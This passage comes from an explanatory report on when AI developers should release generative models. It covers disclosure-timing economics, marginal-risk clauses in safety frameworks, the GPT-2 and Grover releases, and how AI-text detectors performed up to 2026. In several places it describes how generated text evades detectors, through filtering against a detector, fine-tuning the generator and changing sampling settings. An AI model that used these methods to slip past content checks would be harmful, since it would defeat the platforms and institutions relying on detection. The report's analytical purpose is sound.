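Another developer may release an equivalent model first. If it does so at month 3, waiting until month 6 avoids only 300 units of harm, because the rival's model causes the harm from month 3 onward. But the rival's model also supplies most of the benefits from then on, so the public loses three months of benefits instead of six, and the break-even value of b is still 100. A lab that accounts for the rival's release when estimating the harm avoided by waiting must also account for it when estimating the benefits lost.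 If the rival is only 50% likely to release at month 3, waiting avoids 450 units of harm on average.

Release can also make the countermeasure arrive sooner, by giving defenders something to study and customers a reason to ask for protection. In the example, each month gained prevents 48 units of harm. But even if release produced the countermeasure on the first day, 1,536 units of harm would remain, compared with 1,224 if the lab had waited until month 6.

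The argument is much better for a weak model released ahead of a strong one. Suppose a rival will publish a model at month 12 that causes 100 units of harm a month, and defenders need six months from the first public release to build a countermeasure. If the lab releases nothing, total harm by month 24 is 1,128 units. If it publishes a weaker model at month 0 that causes 20 units a month, adoption of the countermeasure reaches 30% by the time the rival's model appears, and total harm falls to about 922 units. That reduction disappears if the countermeasure doesn't work against the stronger model. Detectors trained on older fake speech, for instance, did badly on speech generated by VALL-E.

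### Economic models of disclosure timing

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) studied a similar problem in software in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a social planner, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a flaw private, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more but shortens users' exposure. Because the vendor bears only part of its users' losses, it typically patches later than would be best for society. The planner can't order a patch, but it can shorten the private period, which makes a late patch more expensive for the vendor.

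In a hypothetical example, a vendor can patch a flaw on day 30 at a cost of 100 units, or on day 90 at a cost of 40. Until the patch arrives, users lose 2 units a day while the flaw is private and 10 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a fifth of those losses.

- With no deadline, the early patch costs the vendor 112 and the late one 76, so it waits. The total cost to vendor and users is 220, when it could have been 160.
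- If the planner will publish on day 60, the late patch costs the vendor 124. It patches on day 30, and the flaw never becomes public without a patch.
- If the planner will publish on day 75, the late patch costs the vendor only 100, so it still waits. The total cost rises to 340.

A deadline too lenient to change the vendor's decision can therefore be worse than no deadline. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer private period doesn't always produce a better patch. When some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the planner can publish sooner. Earlier publication sometimes raises the total cost, however, because it leaves the other users more exposed.

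The model depends on vendors responding to disclosure, and the evidence suggests that they do. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure raised a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

The harm rate h is not really constant, and the arrival of a countermeasure can raise it for a while. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, estimated how attacks change when a flaw becomes public and when a patch appears. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, but patching a secret one caused a temporary spike, presumably because attackers could learn from the patch where to look.

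Like a vendor with no deadline, a lab that has promised a detector has little financial reason to hurry, because it pays for the detector but bears little of the harm from fraud.

The game-theoretic paper *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a vendor that discloses a flaw by issuing an update, users who decide whether installing it is worth the trouble, and a hacker who looks for ways in. It finds that disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker could have searched for an unknown flaw cheaply. For a generative model, the equivalent of that search cost would be the cost of building the model independently, which is low for a government but prohibitive for most telephone fraudsters.

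### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the defence that another lab will soon publish, and the related claim that a paper adds little to the existing literature. They do, however, consider what attackers could find out for themselves. The difference seems to be that researchers have to take attackers' abilities as given, whereas other research groups face the same decision and may be using the same excuse.

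Suppose five labs have equivalent models and each expects one of the others to publish within a month. Using the figures from the example above, each lab can say that its own release adds at most 100 units of harm, but if all five waited for the countermeasure, they would avoid 600 units.

The obvious reply is that a lab controls only its own policy. If the other four will publish regardless, the fifth prevents very little by waiting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that restraint could even make things worse. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

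That argument has some force, but every developer can make it about itself. The essay *Marginal Risk is BS* objects that there are only three to ten frontier AI developers, so on a naive count each is responsible for a tenth to a third of the total risk. If the total is unacceptable, a tenth of it may be too. Dividing the risk equally makes sense for accidents, since every additional system is another chance for something to go wrong, but less sense for misuse, since a criminal with one good voice cloner may gain nothing from a second.

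### Marginal-risk clauses

Several companies have written the argument into their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections those capabilities require. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025 and that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline, in this case a world that already contains the competitors' models.

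The clauses differ a good deal. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to reduce safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework says it may adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

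Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this rule would let two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, since neither model would be necessary for the catastrophe.

Anthropic's clause began as a provision for an "extreme emergency" in 2023 and became broader in October 2024. In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee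 who led the rewrite says the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic had given the impression of a firmer promise.

In the version in force since July 2026, the recommendations for the industry and Anthropic's own plans differ widely. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, the industry recommendation is that even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It also publishes a "roadmap" of goals for future safety work, which it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anyone relying on those goals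 to justify a release should therefore estimate the probability that each will be met.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply marginal-risk clauses reliably. A company would have to establish, mostly from public statements, that a competitor's model is as capable as its own but has weaker safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't say for certain whether its own model had crossed a capability threshold.

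Even with perfect information, total misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using two models together. The first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely. An attacker may pick a famous model over a more dangerous one they have never heard of. Accident risks also grow with the number of users, and if two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

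Small increases in risk also compound. If ten companies in turn each accept a 5% increase over the current level, total risk rises by 63%. Williams and colleagues compare this to someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause disease. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

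On 17 July 2026, the EU's AI Office told companies that had signed its code of practice that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards on evidence and procedure (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

A lab has the strongest case for discounting its own contribution to the harm when an equivalent model is already public and attackers are using it, because the lab can check both facts. If the lab is only predicting that a rival will release such a model, its defense depends on two forecasts, one about its competitors and one about the countermeasure.

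### Adaptation buffers

Some capabilities will probably spread whatever a single lab does, and defenders can prepare for that. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation indefinitely is the wrong goal. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Restricting access to a fixed capability therefore means watching a growing number of people, and it becomes less effective over time.

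The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. Controlling them took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, it was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the operators of power grids and water systems, build new defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. A buffer gets longer if developers delay wide release or if better testing shows sooner that a capability is coming. Toner supports delaying wide release for limited periods.

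In the formula, a buffer lets a(t) rise before R. In the worked example, defenders begin when the lab releases the model, and the countermeasure prevents 576 units over the next 24 months. If they begin 12 months before release, adoption is at 30% on release day and the countermeasure prevents 1,080 units. If they begin 18 months before, it prevents 1,152. Most of the gain comes from the first year, which is encouraging because the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

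Those figures are based on defenders starting work when a threat is forecast, before anyone has been harmed. Toner doesn't treat this as certain. The necessary changes may be too hard to make in time, several threats may arrive together, or a new technique may suddenly make models that are already public much more dangerous. In that last case there is no buffer, because other people have the weights on their machines.

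Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, assume that a capability will spread and ask how to reduce the resulting harm. They argue for this approach, which they call adaptation, because limiting access blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Adaptation includes measures that avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage afterwards.

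Remedies are easy to overlook when a lab promises a detector. If a bank refunds customers who are defrauded with a cloned voice, the fraud still happens, but the victims don't lose their savings. Refunds help just as much when no detector recognises the voice generator. But they move the cost to the bank, which had no say in the release.

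## GPT-2 and Grover: releasing text generators to help detect them

In 2019 OpenAI took nine months to publish GPT-2, releasing four versions of increasing size so that others could prepare for the largest. When that version came out in November, OpenAI said it was publishing the code and weights to help people detect GPT-2's output. By then, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had released the fake-news generator Grover because, they said, it was the best detector of its own writing. Both groups published enough test results for outsiders to check the argument.

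### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model can continue an opening sentence with about a page of mostly coherent prose. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as likely misuses. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

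OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model. It hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It called for better "technical and non-technical countermeasures" without saying who should develop them, and it did not promise a detector. It said it would discuss its strategy again in six months. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), language researchers mostly disliked the decision. Many thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

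In May OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version and began calling its approach staged release, with time after each step for people to assess and discuss the model. OpenAI considered this version riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and it believed many other groups could already train something similar. It shared the two larger models privately with partners. It also published sample texts from all four models, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so that anyone could start building detectors.

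The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It expected to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the August model changed its mind. It also said a detector would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of generated text for real use. Existing methods reached the low to mid-90s.

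OpenAI released the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the research behind the decision.

### The evidence before the last release

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories by GPT-2. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. An automatic process produced the stories and used a script to remove obvious faults, because a large disinformation campaign would not have a person choosing the best ones. Readers who noticed errors often excused them because the story seemed plausible.

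OpenAI said the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the full model. But 6.72 was the score of the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI itself had published only three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version OpenAI released in May. Williams and colleagues warned that small steps like these add up under marginal-risk clauses.

The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. It fine-tuned four copies, training each further on a narrower set of texts. The four sets were manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist writing, and anarchist writing. CTEC then generated about 50 passages from each copy and compared their vocabulary and topics with those of the original texts.

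Each copy picked up the vocabulary and much of the argument of its source. The copies sometimes lapsed, as when the white supremacist one attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because one manifesto had quoted opposing views to rebut them. CTEC worried mainly about scale, because extremists try to flood online discussions and a model could write far more comments than they can. The test measured whether the text was consistent with an ideology, but not whether anyone found it persuasive.

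OpenAI also watched public forums where people had previously organized disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual misuse. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

This was reasonable evidence about amateurs, but weak evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, who don't plan operations on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The evidence also came from a period when most people had access only to the smaller versions. Solaiman and colleagues warned that the threat could change if somebody built an easy interface for producing text in bulk, much as an app had let unskilled people make deepfakes.

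### A detector with 95% accuracy

OpenAI built its detector from RoBERTa, a language model that reads a passage in both directions and is better suited to classifying text than writing it. OpenAI trained it further to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. In tests where half the passages were machine-written, it classified about 95% correctly. It was less accurate on short passages, and its accuracy rose above 90% at about 70 words.

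A 95% accurate detector would be hard for a platform to use. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and that the detector errs equally often on both kinds of text. It would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 genuine posts. A 99.9% accurate detector would catch nearly all of the 100 and flag about ten genuine posts. The finished detector's 5% error rate was fifty times the 0.1% upper limit OpenAI had suggested in August. OpenAI said the detector was not accurate enough to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgment, public education and metadata (information other than a post's text, such as the account's activity).

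Accuracy also depended on a setting that any user could change. GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Users can have it choose from all tokens, from only the 40 most likely, or from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, a method called nucleus sampling. OpenAI trained one detector on text that full-size GPT-2 had generated by choosing from the 40 most likely tokens. The detector classified 99.1% of similar test passages correctly, but its accuracy fell to 50.2%, no better than guessing, when GPT-2 chose from all tokens.

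OpenAI could largely fix this by training on nucleus-sampled text. The resulting detector scored 94% to 97% on all three methods and all four model sizes. A detector's builders can handle variations they know about, but an attacker can also fine-tune the generator. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detection method, based on the probability the original GPT-2 assigned to a text, fell from about 84% to 76%.

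CTEC found a much larger drop when it ran text from its extremist models through Grover's detector, which labelled most of that text human but still recognised nearly all genuine human writing. CTEC thought such a detector could still be useful against a network of accounts. If it flagged 2% of machine-written posts and 0.1% of human ones, an automated account with 500 posts would get about ten flags, while a human account with as many posts would usually get none or one. The sample was small, and CTEC still considered real-time detection of fake extremist text unrealistic.

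Attackers also face a trade-off between fooling software and fooling people, because the settings that make generated text harder for software to detect may make it easier for a careful reader to notice. A study by Ippolito and colleagues, which OpenAI's report summarizes, found that human readers had the most difficulty detecting text limited to the most likely words. Software detected this text more easily than nucleus-sampled text.

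### Did publishing the weights help detection?

OpenAI published the weights "to facilitate detection of outputs of GPT-2 models", but conceded that publishing the detector would "let adversaries with access better evade detection". If the detector catches 95% of passages, an attacker with access to it needs to generate about twenty passages to find one that evades detection, which takes little effort with a text generator.

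Releasing the weights helped detection less than OpenAI's stated reason suggests. OpenAI needed GPT-2's output to train the detector, and it had already released plenty of that output in May, including text from the full model. It had also found that RoBERTa made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size. An outside researcher could therefore have built a similar detector without the full model's weights.

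However, a fixed collection of samples doesn't let researchers try new settings or fine-tune the generator, which is where detectors did worst. They need to run the model for that. OpenAI's partners already could, and a team at the University of Texas at Austin was studying how fine-tuning affected detection. But OpenAI had only four partners, and each agreement took long negotiations. Public release let everyone else do this work, though it also gave attackers the same model to experiment with.

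Help with detection was a benefit, but too small to justify the release by itself. OpenAI had better reasons for releasing the full model. Other developers had already published larger models, OpenAI had seen little sign of misuse, and people were using the smaller versions for grammar correction, programming and fiction. OpenAI also wanted to finish the staged release so that other labs would have a complete example to learn from.

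### How Grover worked

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) made a more direct case for releasing a generator as a defence. To study machine-written propaganda before it became common, the researchers built Grover, a model that could produce it. They used the same architecture as GPT-2 and trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. Grover treats an article as five parts: the website, date, authors, headline and body. A user can supply some of these and have Grover write the rest, for example an anti-vaccine story in the style of a particular newspaper.

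The researchers asked crowdworkers to rate articles for trustworthiness on a three-point scale. Articles from propaganda websites averaged 2.19, and Grover's versions of them averaged 2.42. However, Grover wrote ordinary news less convincingly than journalists did.

For the detection test, the team had Grover write new bodies to go with the real headlines and other details of recent news articles. They trained each detector on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles, then tested it on 8,000 new ones. They compared detectors based on Grover, GPT-2, Google's BERT (a model similar to RoBERTa) and FastText, which looks only at short word sequences. The table gives their accuracy on articles by the largest Grover, where guessing would score 50%.

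| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5% |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 67.2% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% |

Zellers and colleagues concluded that Grover itself was the best defence against Grover's text, but the winning detector was more than four times the size of its best rival. Among models of similar size, Grover-Large beat GPT-2 by 9.4 points. The other 12.1 points of the winner's lead came from using a larger Grover, and the team did not test a rival detector that large. The winning detector was also closely related to the generator, since both were saved from the same training run at different stages.

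The researchers had a good explanation for Grover's advantage. They used nucleus sampling, which removes the least likely words at each step, while human writers sometimes use those words. If a generator keeps only the likeliest words that together make up 96% of the probability, a human-written passage of n tokens would stay within that limit with a probability of about 0.96ⁿ, which is 1.7% for 100 tokens and about one in 200,000 for 300. Grover's text always stays within the limit. A detector that ranks words the way Grover does can detect that the unlikely ones are missing, but BERT ranks them differently and so detects this less easily. Removing the limit doesn't prevent detection either, because the generated text then drifts further from human writing as it gets longer.

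The best evidence for releasing Grover came from a test in which defenders had only a few examples of an attacker's work. A detector trained on 16 to 256 articles from Grover-Mega, the attacker's model, did little better than guessing. Adding thousands of articles from the smaller Grover-Large raised its accuracy to about 78%. A public generator can therefore help defenders train a detector before they have seen much of an attacker's own text. But both models in this test came from the same family, and a different kind of generator might not have left the same traces.

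Another way to weaken the detector was to use it to filter out the articles it recognised. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a separate account by the Grover team, which found that the remaining articles were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. In the main Grover paper, Zellers and colleagues write that a similar method, generating many texts and selecting among them, did not work well for very long articles. Filtering may therefore be a greater danger with comments and reviews than with full news stories.

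### The arguments for full release

The Grover team first released the code and the smaller models, and gave the largest model, Grover-Mega, to more than 30 research groups that applied for it. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers wrote that training Grover-Mega cost only $35,000, and argued that existing generators were too clumsy to do much damage and that defenders needed the weights. Zellers also disliked vetting applicants, because it took a lot of time and the team had made up the rules on its own. In September 2019 the team made Grover-Mega available to everyone.

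Zellers added that a serious adversary would probably ignore Grover and train a larger model. This supports the claim that publishing Grover would do little harm, but it weakens the case for Grover as a defence. In the team's tests, Grover detectors did much worse against generators larger than themselves. Grover-Large scored 91.0% against a generator of its own size and 79.5% against the larger Grover-Mega. A well-funded attacker with a still larger model might have had a similar advantage over Grover-Mega.

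Grover's detector did better against the full GPT-2, recognising 96% of its news articles without any training on GPT-2 text. CTEC's researchers greatly reduced detection just by fine-tuning GPT-2 on a few extremist texts, which suggests that this advantage was fragile.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticized OpenAI's delay in 2019, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce published its own model, CTRL, later that year, he accepted that there were dangers but said they were a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* calls CTRL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, the largest language model yet released to the public. Users can steer it with codes for a style or source, such as a product review or a horror story.

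CTRL can also estimate which of its training sources best explains a piece of text. Salesforce presented this as a way to analyze generated text, but it doesn't show whether a machine wrote the text. Salesforce left building a detector to others, hoping that CTRL would advance detection research. It did consult outside experts before the release and set up an email address for discussing the model.

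Brown University students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen replicated GPT-2 to show that OpenAI's delay was futile. In August 2019 they and their colleagues published a model the same size as the full GPT-2 and described it in *OpenGPT-2*. Neither student had worked on language models before. They estimated that training the model took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They called publication "a reasonable first step" against future abuse, citing Grover as proof that large generators were the best detectors.

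Gokaslan and Cohen had also built their model by modifying Grover's code and reusing most of its training settings. The Grover team had published that code to help defenders, but within months it helped two beginners reproduce a model that another lab was withholding as too risky. The two did not release a detector with their replica. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

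Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding GPT-2 slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Others did replicate the model fairly quickly, but researchers also worked on detection during the months it was withheld, which counts against the claim that withholding it slowed countermeasures.

### What the delay bought

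OpenAI hoped researchers would use the nine months to reduce the risk of misuse, and some did. Facebook's AI researchers trained their own model similar to GPT-2 and compared several kinds of detector. Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write fake Amazon and Yelp reviews, then tried to detect them, reaching 97% accuracy on the Amazon reviews with Grover. Another team built GLTR, a tool that highlights unexpected words, and found that it raised the rate at which untrained readers identified machine-written text from 54% to 72%. None of these projects had to wait for OpenAI to publish the full model, though access to it might have shown sooner how badly fine-tuning affected detectors.

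The public was also supposed to use the time to become a little more sceptical of what it read, but OpenAI did not measure whether it did. Respondents to Cornell's survey were still excusing errors in fake stories, although there were no earlier results to compare with.

The delay kept a model of GPT-2's full size from the public for about six months, until Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs. Salesforce and the Grover team followed in September. OpenAI's last two months or so of waiting therefore did little to limit access, though they gave its partners time to finish their studies. Withholding the model would eventually have stopped limiting access anyway. Willison (2024) noted that by May 2024 anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

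OpenAI never made the final release depend on the detector. In August it had named two things that might stop the release, a worrying finding by a partner or misuse of the smaller model, and neither concerned detection accuracy. If it had waited for 99.9% accuracy, it would not have published in November. It also did not report that any platform had started using the detector. In the harm formula, adoption was close to zero on release day, so the delay postponed the harm from misuse but did little to reduce the monthly harm afterwards. The harm appears to have been low anyway, which is probably why an inadequate detector mattered so little.

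Staged release caught on to some extent. AI21 Labs published only a smaller version of its generator, and Hugging Face, which builds language software, decided not to release some of its models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that delaying GPT-2 hadn't been particularly useful because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. In 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* found that staged releases still had no standard length, and that serious research on a model's social effects could take from weeks to years.

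The partnerships limited researchers' independence. Partners had to give OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submission and could not publish without its approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who receives early access. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access to the next model over an unflattering result.

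The most widely used product of the replication effort is a dataset that has little to do with detection. Gokaslan and Cohen rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished dataset of web pages to train their model, and released their version as OpenWebText. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

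### Later models and influence operations

The 2019 tests gave little reason to expect these detectors to work on later models. OpenAI found that detectors trained on a small model's output were worse at recognising text from larger ones, and expected detection to become harder as models grew. Facebook's researchers found that their detectors worked well across similar models trained on similar data, but much less well when the training data differed. Later generators differed from GPT-2 in size and training data. OpenAI built a new text classifier in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and withdrew it within six months because of its low accuracy.

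Solaiman and colleagues had more confidence in methods that don't depend on the text. Before GPT-2 came out, platforms were already looking for accounts that shared an internet address, posted implausibly fast or had suspicious networks of contacts. These signs can expose an operation whether a person or a machine writes its posts. Because platforms already checked for them, OpenAI could rely on these checks without having to predict that somebody would build them. But a wider range of websites would need to start collecting such data, and a student who submits one machine-written essay leaves much less of a trail than a network of fake accounts.

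Influence operations did start using language models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert operations that used its services, with links to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. It said none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience from using them. By then OpenAI hosted its leading models and could close suspicious accounts, but it cannot stop people who downloaded GPT-2 from using it.

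## How well detectors of AI content perform

On 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI released a free tool for judging whether a machine had written a text. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company collected human writing, divided each text into a prompt and a response, and had its own and other developers' language models respond to the same prompts. It then trained a language model to tell the human responses from the machine ones.

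Most trained detectors start from a matched collection of human and machine texts, because a classifier will use any difference between the two sets. If the human texts were all student essays and the machine texts were all news stories, it would learn to recognize essays. Good matching removes such shortcuts, so the detector has to learn the writing patterns of the particular models that produced the machine texts, which the next model may not share.

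### The 2023 classifier

OpenAI set a high threshold so that its AI text detector would rarely flag human writing. On a set of difficult English texts, the detector still wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones and caught only 26% of the AI-written ones.

Suppose a school had run the detector on 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI. It would have flagged 52 of the AI essays, missed the other 148, and wrongly flagged 72 of the 800 human ones, so only 42% of its flags would have been right. A teacher who acted on every flag would have accused more honest students than dishonest ones. If only 50 of the 1,000 essays had been written by AI, about 13% of the flags would have been right.

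OpenAI's classifier did much better on text like its training data. The technology news site The Decoder reported that its AUC was 0.97 on OpenAI's validation texts and 0.66 on the difficult set. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5. OpenAI's previous classifier had scored 0.95 and 0.43, so it did worse than guessing on the difficult texts.

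OpenAI withdrew its AI text detector on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy". The company had said from the start that the detector was unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and on computer code, and much worse in languages other than English. It had also said that the detector couldn't judge predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

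Universities were adopting detectors anyway. According to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023), the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin said that 98% of its customers had adopted its AI detector, which had checked 65 million essays in three months. Academics warned that accused students would struggle to defend themselves because a detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, produces no source document to compare with the essay. If students had written 52 million of those essays themselves, a false positive rate of 9% would have produced about 4.7 million false flags, and a rate of 0.01% would have produced 5,200. Widespread use of an inaccurate detector can therefore cause harm that the harm formula leaves out.

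### New generators

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 text detectors on more than six million passages from 11 language models, covering eight kinds of writing, including news, poetry and recipes. To compare the detectors fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of human texts, then measured how much machine text it caught.

Overall, the detectors caught between 35% and 85% of AI-generated text. ZeroGPT's false positive rate was at least 16.9% at every threshold. A detector trained on GPT-2's output caught 96% of GPT-2's text but only 34% of GPT-4's, while the commercial detector GPTZero caught 97% of GPT-4's text and only 39% of GPT-2's. Changing a generator's settings could lower detection accuracy by up to 38 percentage points.

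RAID compares models from different developers and periods. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) studied how a detector performs as one developer's models succeed each other. They had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT. The versions came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and wrote a new abstract from them. The researchers trained detectors on different sets of versions, always allowing a false positive rate of 1%.

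A detector trained on the same model version that wrote the rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. A detector trained only on the developer's earlier versions caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, Meta's first open-weight Muse model. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward.

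A detector may therefore work for several releases and then fail at the next, rather than getting worse at a steady rate. The two failures coincided with the largest changes in vocabulary between versions, and across all pairs of versions, detectors transferred less well when the vocabularies differed more. A detector's owner can check for this risk by comparing word frequencies, which requires only a sample of the new model's writing.

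Retraining on the new model fixes the problem for that model, but an institution has to cover every model in use. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways to do this. Running all 23 specialized detectors together caught nearly all the AI text, but their separate mistakes added up, and they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

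### The best text detectors

By 2026 the leading text detectors almost never mistook ordinary English prose written by people for AI writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, compared a commercial detector, Pangram 4.1, with general-purpose language models asked to judge each document. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. On documents from 24 public datasets, Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written documents in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

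In the school example, a detector with Gemini's rates would flag 194 of the 200 AI essays. It would be unlikely to flag any of the 800 human essays, because it would wrongly flag only about one in 10,000.

Other tests mostly agree about false positives. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 control pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts, though a test this small can't rule out a false positive rate of about 1.5%. Commercial detectors also differ from one another. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Pangram scored 0.982 overall and GPTZero 0.909. Originality.ai, which had the best total in RAID, scored 0.897 because it flagged more human text. RAID didn't show this tendency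 because it set every detector to the same false positive rate.

On a smaller sample, the general-purpose models' accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose quickly, from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, and closely tracked their overall ability. This partly supports the case for releasing GPT-2 and Grover, but the detection ability came with general progress, years after ChatGPT had made AI essays common.

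### Edited text, mathematics and other languages

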